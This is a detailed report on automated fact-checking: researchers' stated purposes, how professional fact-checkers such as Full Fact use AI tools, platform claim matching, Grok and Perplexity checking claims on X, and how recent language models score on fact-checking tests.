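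They first recommend that researchers supply the missing elements by stating who will use the software and how. The intended users can then object if it wouldn't help them. A fact-checker can tell a researcher that a veracity score is no use, for example, but only if the researcher has said that the score is for fact-checkers. Stating the use also lets critics assess the risks, which they can't do without knowing whether a system will delete posts or just sort a journalist's inbox.

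They also want researchers to think beyond professional journalists, who made up 62% of the data actors named in the papers. The people under scrutiny were mostly social media users, and the two groups rarely overlapped. The study notes that journalists are disproportionately white, male and from wealthier backgrounds, while misinformation often targets marginalised groups or exploits their well-founded distrust of institutions. Ordinary users who correct their friends might sometimes do better than a distant authority. Early work presented automated fact-checking as a tool for citizens, but citizen journalists had almost vanished from the literature by the time of the study.

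The other recommendations are to make sure that technique, use and purpose fit together, with support from existing research, and to test whether the proposed use works. Testing is the most demanding of these and probably the most valuable. A researcher can describe a system as being for journalists without changing the software, but a trial with journalists might show that they have no use for it.

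### How far the findings reach

Some of the numbers follow from the study's definitions. An account clear enough to test is not classed as vague, so the researchers could not have found a vague account with support from research. Likewise, the lack of a named user is part of what defines vague debunking, so it is unsurprising that they found no named users there. The 56% and the mismatches in the clear accounts are more informative.

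Reading only introductions and abstracts probably made the field look vaguer than it was, because some researchers explain the intended use near the end. The choice is still defensible, since earlier work had found that researchers mostly explain their purposes at the start, and many readers get no further. A stronger objection is that a dataset or a new method may have dozens of uses, and its inventors can't be expected to foresee them. According to the study, such researchers can say that they are doing basic research, which would put them under scientific curiosity, a clear category. The study criticizes papers that promise to fight misinformation without saying how. That seems fair, although a researcher may honestly expect a dataset to be useful against misinformation without knowing which newsroom or platform will use it.

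Selecting by citations favours older papers, which have had more time to collect them. None of the 100 papers was published after 2021, so the sample predates ChatGPT and the language models that now write Community Notes. More fundamentally, the study covers stated intentions, and people often use technology in ways its makers never planned. For example, a reader can ask a general-purpose chatbot about inflation even if its developers don't think of it as a fact-checker. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and suggested that others examine the documents of companies and agencies that deploy such systems.

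An independent review suggests that researchers did neglect users, and that this finding does not come from counting only famous papers. *Automated Fact-Checking to Support Professional Practices* (Dierickx, Lindén and Opdahl, 2023) reviews 267 papers from 2017 onwards, selected from a March 2022 search of three academic databases. About 20% considered end users, 15% considered journalism, and only 21 papers considered both. The reviewers defined an end user as a professional fact-checker, so they may have undercounted work on tools for ordinary readers, but this probably doesn't account for all of the roughly 80% of papers that did not consider end users.

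### Are newer papers clearer?

Chamoun and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2023 study, came closest to repeating it, with mixed results. They ran their sorting program on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, using the same categories.

| | 2023 study (papers to 2021) | Later papers (2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated external fact-checking | 22% | 7.8% |
| Assisted external fact-checking | 18% | 27.5% |
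| Aim to replace human fact-checkers | 24% | 3.9% |
| Aim to identify misleading claims | 36% | 55.9% |
| Aim to generate justifications | 9% | 21.6% |

On these figures, researchers have largely given up on replacing fact-checkers and moved towards helping them. This reverses the trend in the older sample, where proposals for replacement became more common over time. Chamoun and colleagues attribute the change to a growing awareness of what language models cannot do. They also found more papers driven by scientific curiosity, many of them tests of language models. But vague debunking increased as well, so papers still often left open whether a human would stay involved.

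The program's labels overlapped with human ones by only about 35% on average, which is a serious weakness here. The researchers argue that individual errors cancel out across many papers. That holds only if the errors go in all directions, and they report that the program sometimes defaulted to vague debunking because the category is so broad. If it put some fully automated systems there, one category would have fallen and the other risen with no change in the papers themselves. With only about 100 papers in each group, the rise from 18% to 27.5% could also easily be chance, while the fall from 22% to 7.8% is harder to dismiss. The move away from full automation is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

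Xiao and Mayer, however, conclude from their review of the wider field that academics still favour fully automated detection, while platforms and commercial services combine software with human decisions. Their review goes back to 2009 and includes programs that look for suspicious accounts and websites. Only about 15% of the papers they reviewed deal with individual claims, so researchers who work on checking claims may have turned towards tools that assist people without the rest of the field doing the same.

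Researchers who work on detecting hate speech are often vague about purpose too. Chamoun and colleagues also had people label 49 highly cited papers from that field. About 64% of the purposes they recorded were vague, mostly because the researchers never explained who would act once the software had found a hateful post.

There seems to be no comparable count for papers from 2025 and 2026, and individual examples are mixed. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes a tool whose terms of use state its purpose, its target users and who should not use it. The browser extension from Nguyen-Truong and colleagues and the assistant from Churina and colleagues are clearly for readers, and both teams tested them on people. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) examines an automated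 system called DEFAME and considers what users might do with its verdicts, such as believe a wrong one and post it on social media. It recommends warning users that the system can make mistakes.

The possible users now also include software. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, still describes journalists as the most frequent intended users of automated fact-checking, but proposes that AI agents should use it too. These are programs that search the web and act for a person, and fact-checking would help them avoid being misled by false information. In *MEDIAREF*, the background checks are for "both humans and automated systems", but the human ratings of the checks came from two of the researchers, not from the journalists or readers who would rely on them.

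Other recent work would still fall into the old categories. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model programs extract claims, find evidence, reach a verdict and write an explanation. In the introduction, the researchers mention a need for software that can assist with checking claims, but not whom it would assist. Under the 2023 rules, the paper would probably count as vague debunking. Much later, in a section on ethics, the researchers name "journalists, moderators, researchers, or end users", who would need quite different things from the system, and add that it should not replace human judgement.

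The evaluation involved none of them. Gaddam and colleagues tested the system on LIAR, a 2017 collection of 12,836 political statements. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had used the introduction to the LIAR paper as their opening example of vagueness. The basic version of the system answered "uncertain" about 70% of the time. Since the test allowed only true or false, the researchers scored it twice, counting every "uncertain" first as false and then as true, and got accuracies of 48.5% and 52%. An older classifier that retrieves no evidence scored 65.2%. At the workshop described in *Overview of ROMCIR 2026* (2026), the language researcher Tommaso Caselli urged the field to work with practitioners and to measure outcomes instead of benchmark scores. This test illustrates why, because its accuracy score is the same for a journalist, who might welcome an "uncertain" that came with three relevant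 documents, and for a moderator with a queue of posts, who would gain very little from it.

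## How do professional fact-checkers use automation?

Researchers name journalists more often than any other users of automated fact-checking. Professional fact-checking organisations use AI mostly to find and process material, while people decide the verdict. In February 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members about the previous year, and 141 organisations in 71 countries answered, more than three quarters of the membership. Of these, 53.3% had built AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. The most common use was research and gathering information (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%). Only 30.7% used AI for writing or editing.

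| Share of organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI at all | 20% | 5.1% |
| Have formal guidelines for AI | 32% | 50.4% |
| Expect AI to play a supporting role over the next three years | 66.9% | 73% |
| Expect AI to take the lead | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The survey's list of uses didn't include reaching a verdict, so an organisation that used a language model to reach verdicts would have had to tick "other". Interviews and fact-checkers' descriptions of their own tools are better evidence of whether organisations do this.

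### A day with Full Fact's tools

More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's software, so its tools show which tasks a well-equipped newsroom can hand over to software.

Fact-checkers use software to narrow down far more material than anyone could read. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* reports an average of 240,437 pieces of content a day that Full Fact, or one of a dozen other organisations with the same tools, could in principle check. The software discards more than 99% of them as opinions, predictions, repeated claims or topics too abstract to have much effect. People then choose from the several dozen claims that remain.

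The editor sees the claims on a web dashboard, which Nyariki (2025) describes in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*. Each claim comes with a link to the original clip or post. The editor can search by topic or speaker and see where else a claim has appeared. An optional setting lists the claims most likely to do harm first, using a score that combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. The score builds on research by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, who studied cases such as mob attacks on health workers during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

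The first part of that score seems to conflict with Full Fact's statement, earlier in 2025, that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because a program can't estimate how wrong a claim is without some estimate of the truth. Nobody publishes this estimate, and it only changes the order of a list. But if the software rates a false claim as roughly accurate, the claim may drop so far down the list that no one reads it, and editors can't easily tell that they missed it.

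When the prime minister answers questions in the House of Commons, software transcribes the session live and runs claim matching at the same time, so staff learn of a repeated claim while the session is still going on. For a two-hour podcast, a generative model picks out the passages that make specific health claims or give health advice, and a fact-checker watches only those. Full Fact found serious vaccine misinformation in a popular podcast this way.

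After a claim is chosen, people do most of the work. A fact-checker researches it and, where appropriate, offers the speaker a chance to reply. People also write the article, so the editor who approves it is reviewing a colleague's argument and sources rather than a verdict proposed by software, although software has strongly influenced which claim was checked.

The tools seem to save time. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes a survey of partner organisations in the Arab world. Before using the tools, only one said that media monitoring usually took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour. These are the users' own estimates, the two questions differ slightly, and Full Fact sells licences for the software. Some saving is still easy to believe, since reading a transcript is much faster than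 listening to a broadcast.

### What a fact-checker wants the software to show

Warren and colleagues wanted to know what a tool would have to explain before fact-checkers could rely on it. In June and July 2024, they interviewed ten fact-checkers over Zoom for about an hour each. Each participant described a claim they had recently worked on, the tools they used at each step and how they explained their decisions to readers. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes and found no new ones after the eighth interview. The sample was small and all the interviews were in English, but the participants came from five continents and included fact-checkers from Argentina and Zimbabwe.

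People wanted more explanation when a mistake would have more serious consequences for them. Few cared how claim-detection tools worked. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that Full Fact's live tool tended to flag figures and words like "highest" and "lowest". This rough theory was enough for him to use the tool, since he could ignore any useless claims it suggested.

The fact-checkers wanted to see the source and the relevant passage for any evidence, so that they could click through and check. Six of the ten described bad experiences with using chatbots to find evidence. A Ukrainian journalist had asked ChatGPT about public figures in her country and got wrong answers. Some of the same people found chatbots useful for summarising long documents they already had, where errors are much easier to spot.

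Fact-checkers asked for the most explanation when software proposes a verdict. Warren and colleagues sort these demands into the why, the how and the who. The why is the evidence for the verdict, which for the inflation claim from late May 2022 would include the line of the official table that gives 9% for the Consumer Prices Index. The how is the way the software reached the verdict, including which terms it searched for, which other indices it found and why it excluded them. The who covers the makers of the system and the data they trained it on. Seven participants considered this information essential for knowing when to rely on a tool. The Nigerian journalist had found that transcription tools failed on his accent.

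Percentages didn't meet these needs. One Polish participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that the report behind the verdict came from a scientist with several retracted papers.

Fact-checkers ask for this much detail partly because they owe it to their own readers. Participants described writing up their checks so that anyone could repeat them, including the website and page number. Some avoided paid tools because readers without a subscription couldn't repeat the check. Under those rules, it is hard to publish a software verdict if nobody can retrace how the software reached it, even if the verdict is correct.

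The participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to match what the software did. A Polish fact-checker would accept clues that her readers could follow, even if the "black box" worked differently inside. An American journalist worried that a tool might invent its methodology. Her worry seems more serious, because a language model can write a tidy account of a search it never made. A log of the queries it sent would solve part of the problem, but it is much harder to record why a model gave one document more weight than another.

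### Language models and house rules

By 2025 fact-checkers had more experience with language models, and their organisations had begun to write rules for using them. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations that together operate in 41 countries. Some participants only used chatbots, while others had built their own systems or chatbots for the public. All of them said that people lead the work and language models assist. They also had similar complaints about invented facts, inconsistent answers, sources they couldn't trace and uneven quality across languages.

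A companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), reports that the interviews took place between May and September 2025 and quotes them at greater length. One participant blamed some of the errors on companies that develop AI in one part of the world for platforms used everywhere. Another expressed the common view that "AI can assist, but human judgment should guide the final decision." Participants held the same view of AI-written Community Notes.

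Fact-checking organisations' public chatbots are hard to classify as human-in-the-loop or fully automated. If a chatbot answers a reader's claim with an article that staff wrote earlier, a person decided the verdict and the software only found it. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) reports, for example, that the Spanish organisation Maldita.es used AI to automate its WhatsApp service for readers' questions in 2020. If the chatbot writes a new verdict, however, nobody has approved it, so the organisation is doing fully automated fact-checking for that reader, even if its staff emphasise human judgement.

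*Fact-checking* (Fengler, 2026) describes a study presented at a German conference on journalism and communication research. The researchers compared interviews with fact-checkers to the guidelines of 18 organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy between them. The interviewees used AI for monitoring, research, production and distribution, but insisted that people remain responsible for all content. The guidelines also require human oversight and transparency about AI, and they often prohibit the automated production of content.

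This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because Fengler's report gives no number of interviews and both sides of the comparison are statements about how people should work. A fact-checker who has read their organisation's rules will probably repeat them to a researcher. Observing fact-checkers at work, or comparing drafts with published articles, would show whether they follow the rules when they are busy. Organisations with written guidelines may also be more careful than others, and only half of those in the network's survey had any.

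Of the 130 organisations in the survey, 40% said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6% said they don't, and 51.5% said the question didn't apply to them. So about nine in ten of those that answered yes or no said they disclose it. The "not applicable" answers are harder to interpret. Many of these organisations may use AI only for minor jobs, but each decides for itself what counts as significant.

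Fact-checkers have less control over the verdict when they check whether a picture or recording is real. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of what the organisation now checks is false content made with AI. Fact-checkers often put suspect files through detection software, which returns a verdict with a percentage. An Indian participant in the study by Warren and colleagues recalled being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated, and said the tool's score made him more confident, so the software contributed a good part of the verdict he gave. Several participants ran the same file through more than one detector, which is sensible but helps less if the detectors tend to fail on the same files. The fact-checkers in the study that Fengler describes considered such tools unreliable, and found it hard to explain to readers what "60–70% AI-generated" means.

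### Why the Duke team brought people back

The Duke Reporters' Lab had earlier tried an app, Squash, that matched live speeches to existing fact-checks and displayed the results on screen before anyone at the lab had looked at them.

Bill Adair and Mark Stencel, the lab's directors, admitted in *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020) that some of Squash's matches were "comically bad". Donald Trump might say something about space travel, and Squash would bring up a fact-check about the bureaucracy of building a road. The number of matches also depended on how often journalists had checked the speaker before. Squash might find several dozen for a speech by Trump, many of them irrelevant, but none for one by Andrew Yang, then a newcomer to national politics.

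The team responded with Gardener, a tool that let a person choose which of Squash's suggested matches to show. Adair and Stencel called the first tests promising but gave no error rates.

In a second Duke project, the lab sent journalists at The Washington Post, The New York Times and elsewhere a daily email of the most promising claims that the ClaimBuster program had found in cable news transcripts and on Twitter. Many recipients ignored the emails, which looked the same every day and included remarks by television reporters that no fact-checker wanted. So in 2019 the lab hired a student, Andrew Donohue, to pick one or two claims and write a livelier message called "Best of the Bot". The first was about a tweet from Joe Biden's campaign, which said that the Obama administration had ended immigration raids on workplaces. PolitiFact checked the claim and rated it "Half True".

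Earlier anecdotes had suggested that personal messages worked better than automated emails. A tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company had already appeared in the emails, but the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel checked it after someone from the lab got in touch. A few such examples are weak evidence, and the lab made no controlled comparison.

With Gardener, a person kept errors away from viewers. Better software should reduce the need for that, since today's language models would probably not confuse space travel with road building. Donohue's job, however, was to get busy journalists to read a list that was already reasonably good, so more accurate software alone might not have replaced him.

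### One verdict, thousands of posts

Squash applied old verdicts to one speech at a time. A social media platform can use the same idea to spread a single verdict across thousands of posts. Suppose a fact-checker reads a post which says that British inflation reached 15% in April 2022, rates it false and links it to an article with the official figures. The platform's software converts the post into a vector, as Full Fact's matching tool does, and compares it with the vectors of other posts. A common measure of how close two vectors are is the cosine similarity:

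similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors used in practice contain hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation works the same way with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

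The platform then sets a threshold. At 0.95, the software would treat these two posts as the same claim and put the fact-checker's label on both, but at 0.97 it would leave the second unlabelled. The software compares new posts in the same way as they arrive, so the fact-checker judges a claim once and the software applies that judgement to later repeats.

No threshold classifies every post correctly. People reword what they repeat, which is why, according to ClaimCheck's *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps*, technology has trouble recognising politicians' repeated claims. A lower threshold catches more rewordings but also lets in posts with a different meaning. "Inflation reached 9% in April 2022" differs from the false post by one number, and it is true on the Consumer Prices Index. Someone who quotes the false post to mock it uses nearly all the same words.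 Engineers can add checks on names, numbers and dates, as Full Fact did for people and places, but each check can also fail.

Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. If the software attaches the verdict to 10,000 posts and 98% of the matches are right, 200 posts carry a "false" label for a claim they don't contain. The fact-checker's article may be accurate, and the fact-checker has never seen those 200 posts. Readers may disbelieve something true and may blame the fact-checker for the wrong label. If the platform also limits the spread of labelled posts, as Meta did in its fact-checking programme, the people who wrote them lose part of their audience.

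A mistake in the original verdict does more damage at first than wrong matches do, because it makes the label wrong on all 9,800 correctly matched posts. But it is easier to repair, since the fact-checker can correct one article and the platform can update every label linked to it. Wrong matches have no single cause to fix, so somebody has to find them post by post, usually after a complaint.

Newsrooms also use matching, but a person usually checks the matches before they reach the public. At Full Fact, a staff member looks at a suggested match before asking anyone for a correction. Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, has a similar tool for spotting repeated claims. A bad match in either newsroom takes up a moment of someone's time. Platforms could partly copy this approach by having a person review borderline matches or matches on the most widely read posts.

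### Should the verdict stay with people?

Professional fact-checkers have good arguments for deciding the verdict themselves. First, many claims make sense only in context. The Ukrainian journalist in the study by Warren and colleagues thought that software might verify a picture, but that explaining a manipulated quotation took cultural and social knowledge. Second, fact-checkers want the court document, the dataset or the person who made the claim, whereas research systems mostly rely on second-hand accounts. The same journalist had asked experts whether a figure about the environment was realistic. Third, fact-checkers say that someone has to be accountable for the result. At one Polish organisation, the whole team must agree before an article appears, partly to guard against one person's bias.

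Fact-checkers have an interest in how far their work is automated. Fengler observes that when they insist on human responsibility, they are also defending their professional authority. Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021) reassured readers that fact-checkers' jobs were "safe for the foreseeable future" in the same passage that explained why full automation was a long way off. All the interview studies cited here were limited to fact-checkers and their colleagues.

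An interested party can still be right, so each argument needs testing. Those about what software can't do may go out of date. Language models have improved a great deal since Warren and colleagues did their interviews in 2024 and Bozkurt and colleagues did theirs in 2025, but they still make mistakes. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases after it had already published a fact-check. This shows that publishing a correct verdict isn't enough to make every model repeat it. The test doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general, because Full Fact used stories it had picked for its own work.

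The argument about responsibility would hold even if software became very accurate, because readers would still need someone to take complaints to. But it supports less than fact-checkers sometimes claim, since an editor can take responsibility for a draft that software researched and wrote, if the editor has time to examine it. Responsibility requires a person who can refuse to publish. Whether people should also do the research depends on whether they do it better than software.

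Fact-checkers' choices about what to automate don't show whether they are more concerned about errors or about protecting their profession. They have happily automated monitoring, which used to take up a lot of staff time, so they are clearly not protecting every task. They still decide the verdict themselves, as either motive would lead them to do, because errors do the most harm there and their professional standing is also most at stake. The share of organisations that expect AI to take the lead is falling, which could also come from either experience with its errors or anxiety about jobs.

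Leaving verdicts to people limits how many claims get checked, because human checking is slow and there are few people to do it. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025. Every topic on the survey's list lost coverage, and the share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. Ryan counted a net loss of 23 fact-checking projects that year. Lack of money probably explains much of the decline, since 89.1% of organisations named funding among their biggest challenges. Automated verdicts might not have prevented it, but more claims go unchecked when there are fewer people to check them.

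Faster monitoring can only partly fix that. Suppose a fact-checker spends two hours of an eight-hour day looking for claims and six hours checking one. Software that halved the search time would let them do about a sixth more checking, and software that eliminated it would let them do a third more. These gains would be useful, but they are small compared with the several dozen plausible claims that Full Fact's tools find every day. A much larger increase would require software to do much of the research, and perhaps decide some of the verdicts.

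In 2021, Full Fact was working on a prototype for "robochecking" the few sentences simple enough to test against trustworthy data. It expected the results to be useful even if the tool couldn't confidently classify a claim as true or false, because they could point fact-checkers to statements worth a closer look. A person would still have decided what to tell the public. However, participants in the interviews by Bozkurt and colleagues said that their audiences increasingly take claims straight to AI chatbots, which will answer whether or not a fact-checker has looked at the claim.

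## How well does fully automated fact-checking work in public use?

People usually question chatbots in private, so outsiders can't count how often they ask for a claim to be checked or see the answers. On X, however, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts a public answer underneath. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account on X. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these exchanges, which are the best available evidence on fully automated fact-checking outside a laboratory.

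Suppose a politician posts that "inflation reached 9% last month" and a reader tags Grok. Grok searches the web and recent posts on X, then publishes a verdict that no editor has seen. The reader and anyone else who relies on the answer are data actors, and the politician is the data subject. xAI, the model owner, chooses Grok's instructions and decides who gets an answer. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that only paying subscribers now get an answer when demand is high. Perplexity owns its bot but runs it on a platform it does not own.

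### Who asks, and who reads the answers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language request for a fact-check that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. They reported 1,671,841 requests in the February 2026 version. Version 5, which appeared in September 2026 with two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, reports 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. The lower figure averages more than 6,000 requests a day.

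People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. According to the February version, supporters of both parties were also more likely to question posts by Republicans, and fact-checking made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

Few people other than the person asking see a typical Grok answer on X. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in many languages, from its arrival on X in March 2025 until late May. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. In the sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once, but this is hard to interpret because someone who asked ten times could easily be sampled only once. Many people were also probably just trying Grok out in those first three months.

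Wack and Warren have newer data from a 10% random sample of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". After they dropped deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 questioned posts remained. They then looked up these posts in Community Notes records.

| On the same 29,294 posts | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| What readers got | 30,390 answers | Notes on 968 posts (3.3%) |
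| Median delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
| Can it tell readers that a post is true? | Yes | No |

That is about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. The comparison favors Grok, because the sample includes only posts that somebody had asked Grok about. It also counts a reply that a few dozen people may have seen the same as a note shown to everyone who sees the post. Grok is still faster, though. Only 5.7% of the 968 posts already had a visible note when the first person asked Grok.

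Only 30.4% of the answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A reader told only that "reports confirm this" can't click through to the source, as professional fact-checkers insist on doing, and has to take the verdict on trust.

### How often do the bots agree with fact-checkers?

For version 5 of their paper, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, a model from 2025, gave the same rating as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the February version, which used only 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, against 64.0% among the fact-checkers, a statistically significant difference. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers has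 nearly closed since then, but more than half of the change comes from the fact-checkers agreeing less with one another on the larger set of posts.

No system could have scored close to 100% on this test, because the three fact-checkers did not always agree. If two rate a post false and the third rates it uncertain, the best possible answer matches only two of the three. Assuming that all three rated every post, a program that always chose the most common rating would have matched an individual fact-checker between 73% and 80% of the time. Grok's score of 58% was well below that range, but a fourth professional might have agreed with the other three about as often.

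This doesn't mean Grok is as accurate as a fact-checker, because the score treats every disagreement alike. Two professionals checking the inflation post may both find the official 9% figure, but one may rate the post true and the other uncertain because the politician never said which index he meant. The score penalizes that disagreement as much as it would penalize a bot that invented a figure and rated the post false. The professionals may also agree on a wrong rating, in which case a bot that rated the post correctly would lose points.

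Comparisons with Community Notes have the same weakness. Citing the first version of the Renault paper, Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had called misleading. Some of these ratings must be errors, but a note can also object to a post that is literally true. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. It classified 37.4% as disputing the framing, missing context or some detail but not the central claim, and 57.3% as directly contradicting Grok.

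The two bots also often disagreed with each other. In the February version, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. For 13.6% of posts, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong. Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried it through xAI's interface for software developers than when it answered on X. Both tests used xAI's models, so part of the problem seems to lie in how xAI deployed the bot.

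AI fact-checks influence people whether they are right or wrong. In a preregistered survey experiment, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks shifted the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. The researchers found no such split with Perplexity. These results come from the February version, and the comparison with professionals is between separate studies, whose claims may have differed in difficulty.

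### What can newer models do?

The largest test of models on political claims is already out of date. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims it checked between 2007 and 2024. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire".

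They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were right, and recall is the share of the claims with that rating that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If PolitiFact rated 20 claims "Half True" and a model gave that rating to ten claims, five of them correctly, then the model's precision is 0.5 (5/10), its recall is 0.25 (5/20) and its F1, which combines the two, is 0.33. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. This measure is harsh because a model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets no more credit than one that answers "True".

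In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without search or other help. Models that reason step by step before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found anything useful with it. The researchers then gave every model the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, which raised scores by 233% on average and the best score to 0.90.

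That last result is much less impressive than it looks, because the database included PolitiFact's article on the same claim the model was judging. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by copying it. DeVerna and colleagues tested something closer to claim matching, which is useful but shows very little about how a model would handle a claim nobody has checked.

All 15 models are now old. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Their low scores don't indicate how well the best models of late 2026 perform, but good evidence is important in newer tests too.

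Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine systems on four collections of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the systems used documents picked by human annotators instead of those they had retrieved themselves. In a smaller test, the researchers gave 63 real claims from the AVeriTeC collection to Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model.

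| What the model received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% |
| The claim and poorly retrieved evidence | 38.1% |
| The claim and evidence that people had selected | 87.3% |

With no evidence, the model got 51 claims right from their wording and its own knowledge, but it got only 24 right after reading the wrong documents. There are so few claims that the difference between 81% and 87% could be chance, but the drop in the middle row is much too large for that. The 81% probably overstates how well the model would do on new claims, because AVeriTeC draws on published fact-checks that may have been in the model's training data. To reduce this problem, *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) includes a test that uses only claims from articles published after GPT-4o's training data ended.

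The newest systems have better ways to avoid the problem in the table's middle row. They plan their own searches, read the results and search again if the claim is still unsettled. The agents in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* can search the web, find earlier copies of a picture and work out where it was taken. Current models are also very accurate when the evidence is good. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a competition entry that combined several models to check scientific claims and scored 93.5% on the development data. Adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest single models in the test, raised this to 96.2%, and most of the remaining errors came from flaws in the test itself. Social media posts don't come with their evidence attached, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy a reader on X can expect.

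Tests of chatbots in public use have had mixed results. In January 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false news claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But in a Full Fact test the same month, several models repeated misinformation.

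These tests can't establish a trend, because the claims were different each time and the testers chose them to be difficult. Google made a similar objection to the August test, telling NPR that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures had given people useful context and links. Its objection to the questions is fair, because a test made up of propaganda can't show how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks about ordinary news. Such a test does show how chatbots respond when someone has deliberately spread a falsehood, which is when people most need a fact-check.

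### The case for leaving people out

The strongest practical argument for full automation is that most people who want a claim checked would otherwise get no answer. Professionals can't keep up with the claims, and volunteers don't check all the rest. Of the posts that X users questioned in early 2026, 84.4% had not received a Community Note by October, not even a hidden one. A program that is right most of the time could therefore still do a lot of good, provided that readers remember it is sometimes wrong.

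Bots also confirm true claims, which other systems rarely do. Wack and Warren distinguish between the mistakes of believing something false and doubting something true. Fact-checking concentrates on the first. Across about 118,000 published checks, 39 organisations rated only 8% of the claims true. Volunteers on X wrote 2,981 notes supporting questioned posts, but X's software never displays such notes. Grok answers whatever people ask, and it judged 51.4% of the 19,042 posts that got a definite verdict to be true.

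Random guessing could also produce an even split between true and false verdicts, so the researchers had one of Perplexity's models judge 600 of the same posts without seeing Grok's verdicts. Where the Perplexity model reached a definite answer, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, so Grok was not guessing. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because two models that read the same misleading web pages can make the same mistake. The safest reading is that a large share of what people doubt on X is accurate, but an exact figure would need human checkers.

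Confirming these posts has some value. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news, and an experiment in which warnings about misinformation made people doubt accurate reports as well. A reader who wrongly suspects that the official inflation figure is a lie benefits a good deal from being told quickly that it is the published rate, which no newsroom would write an article to confirm.

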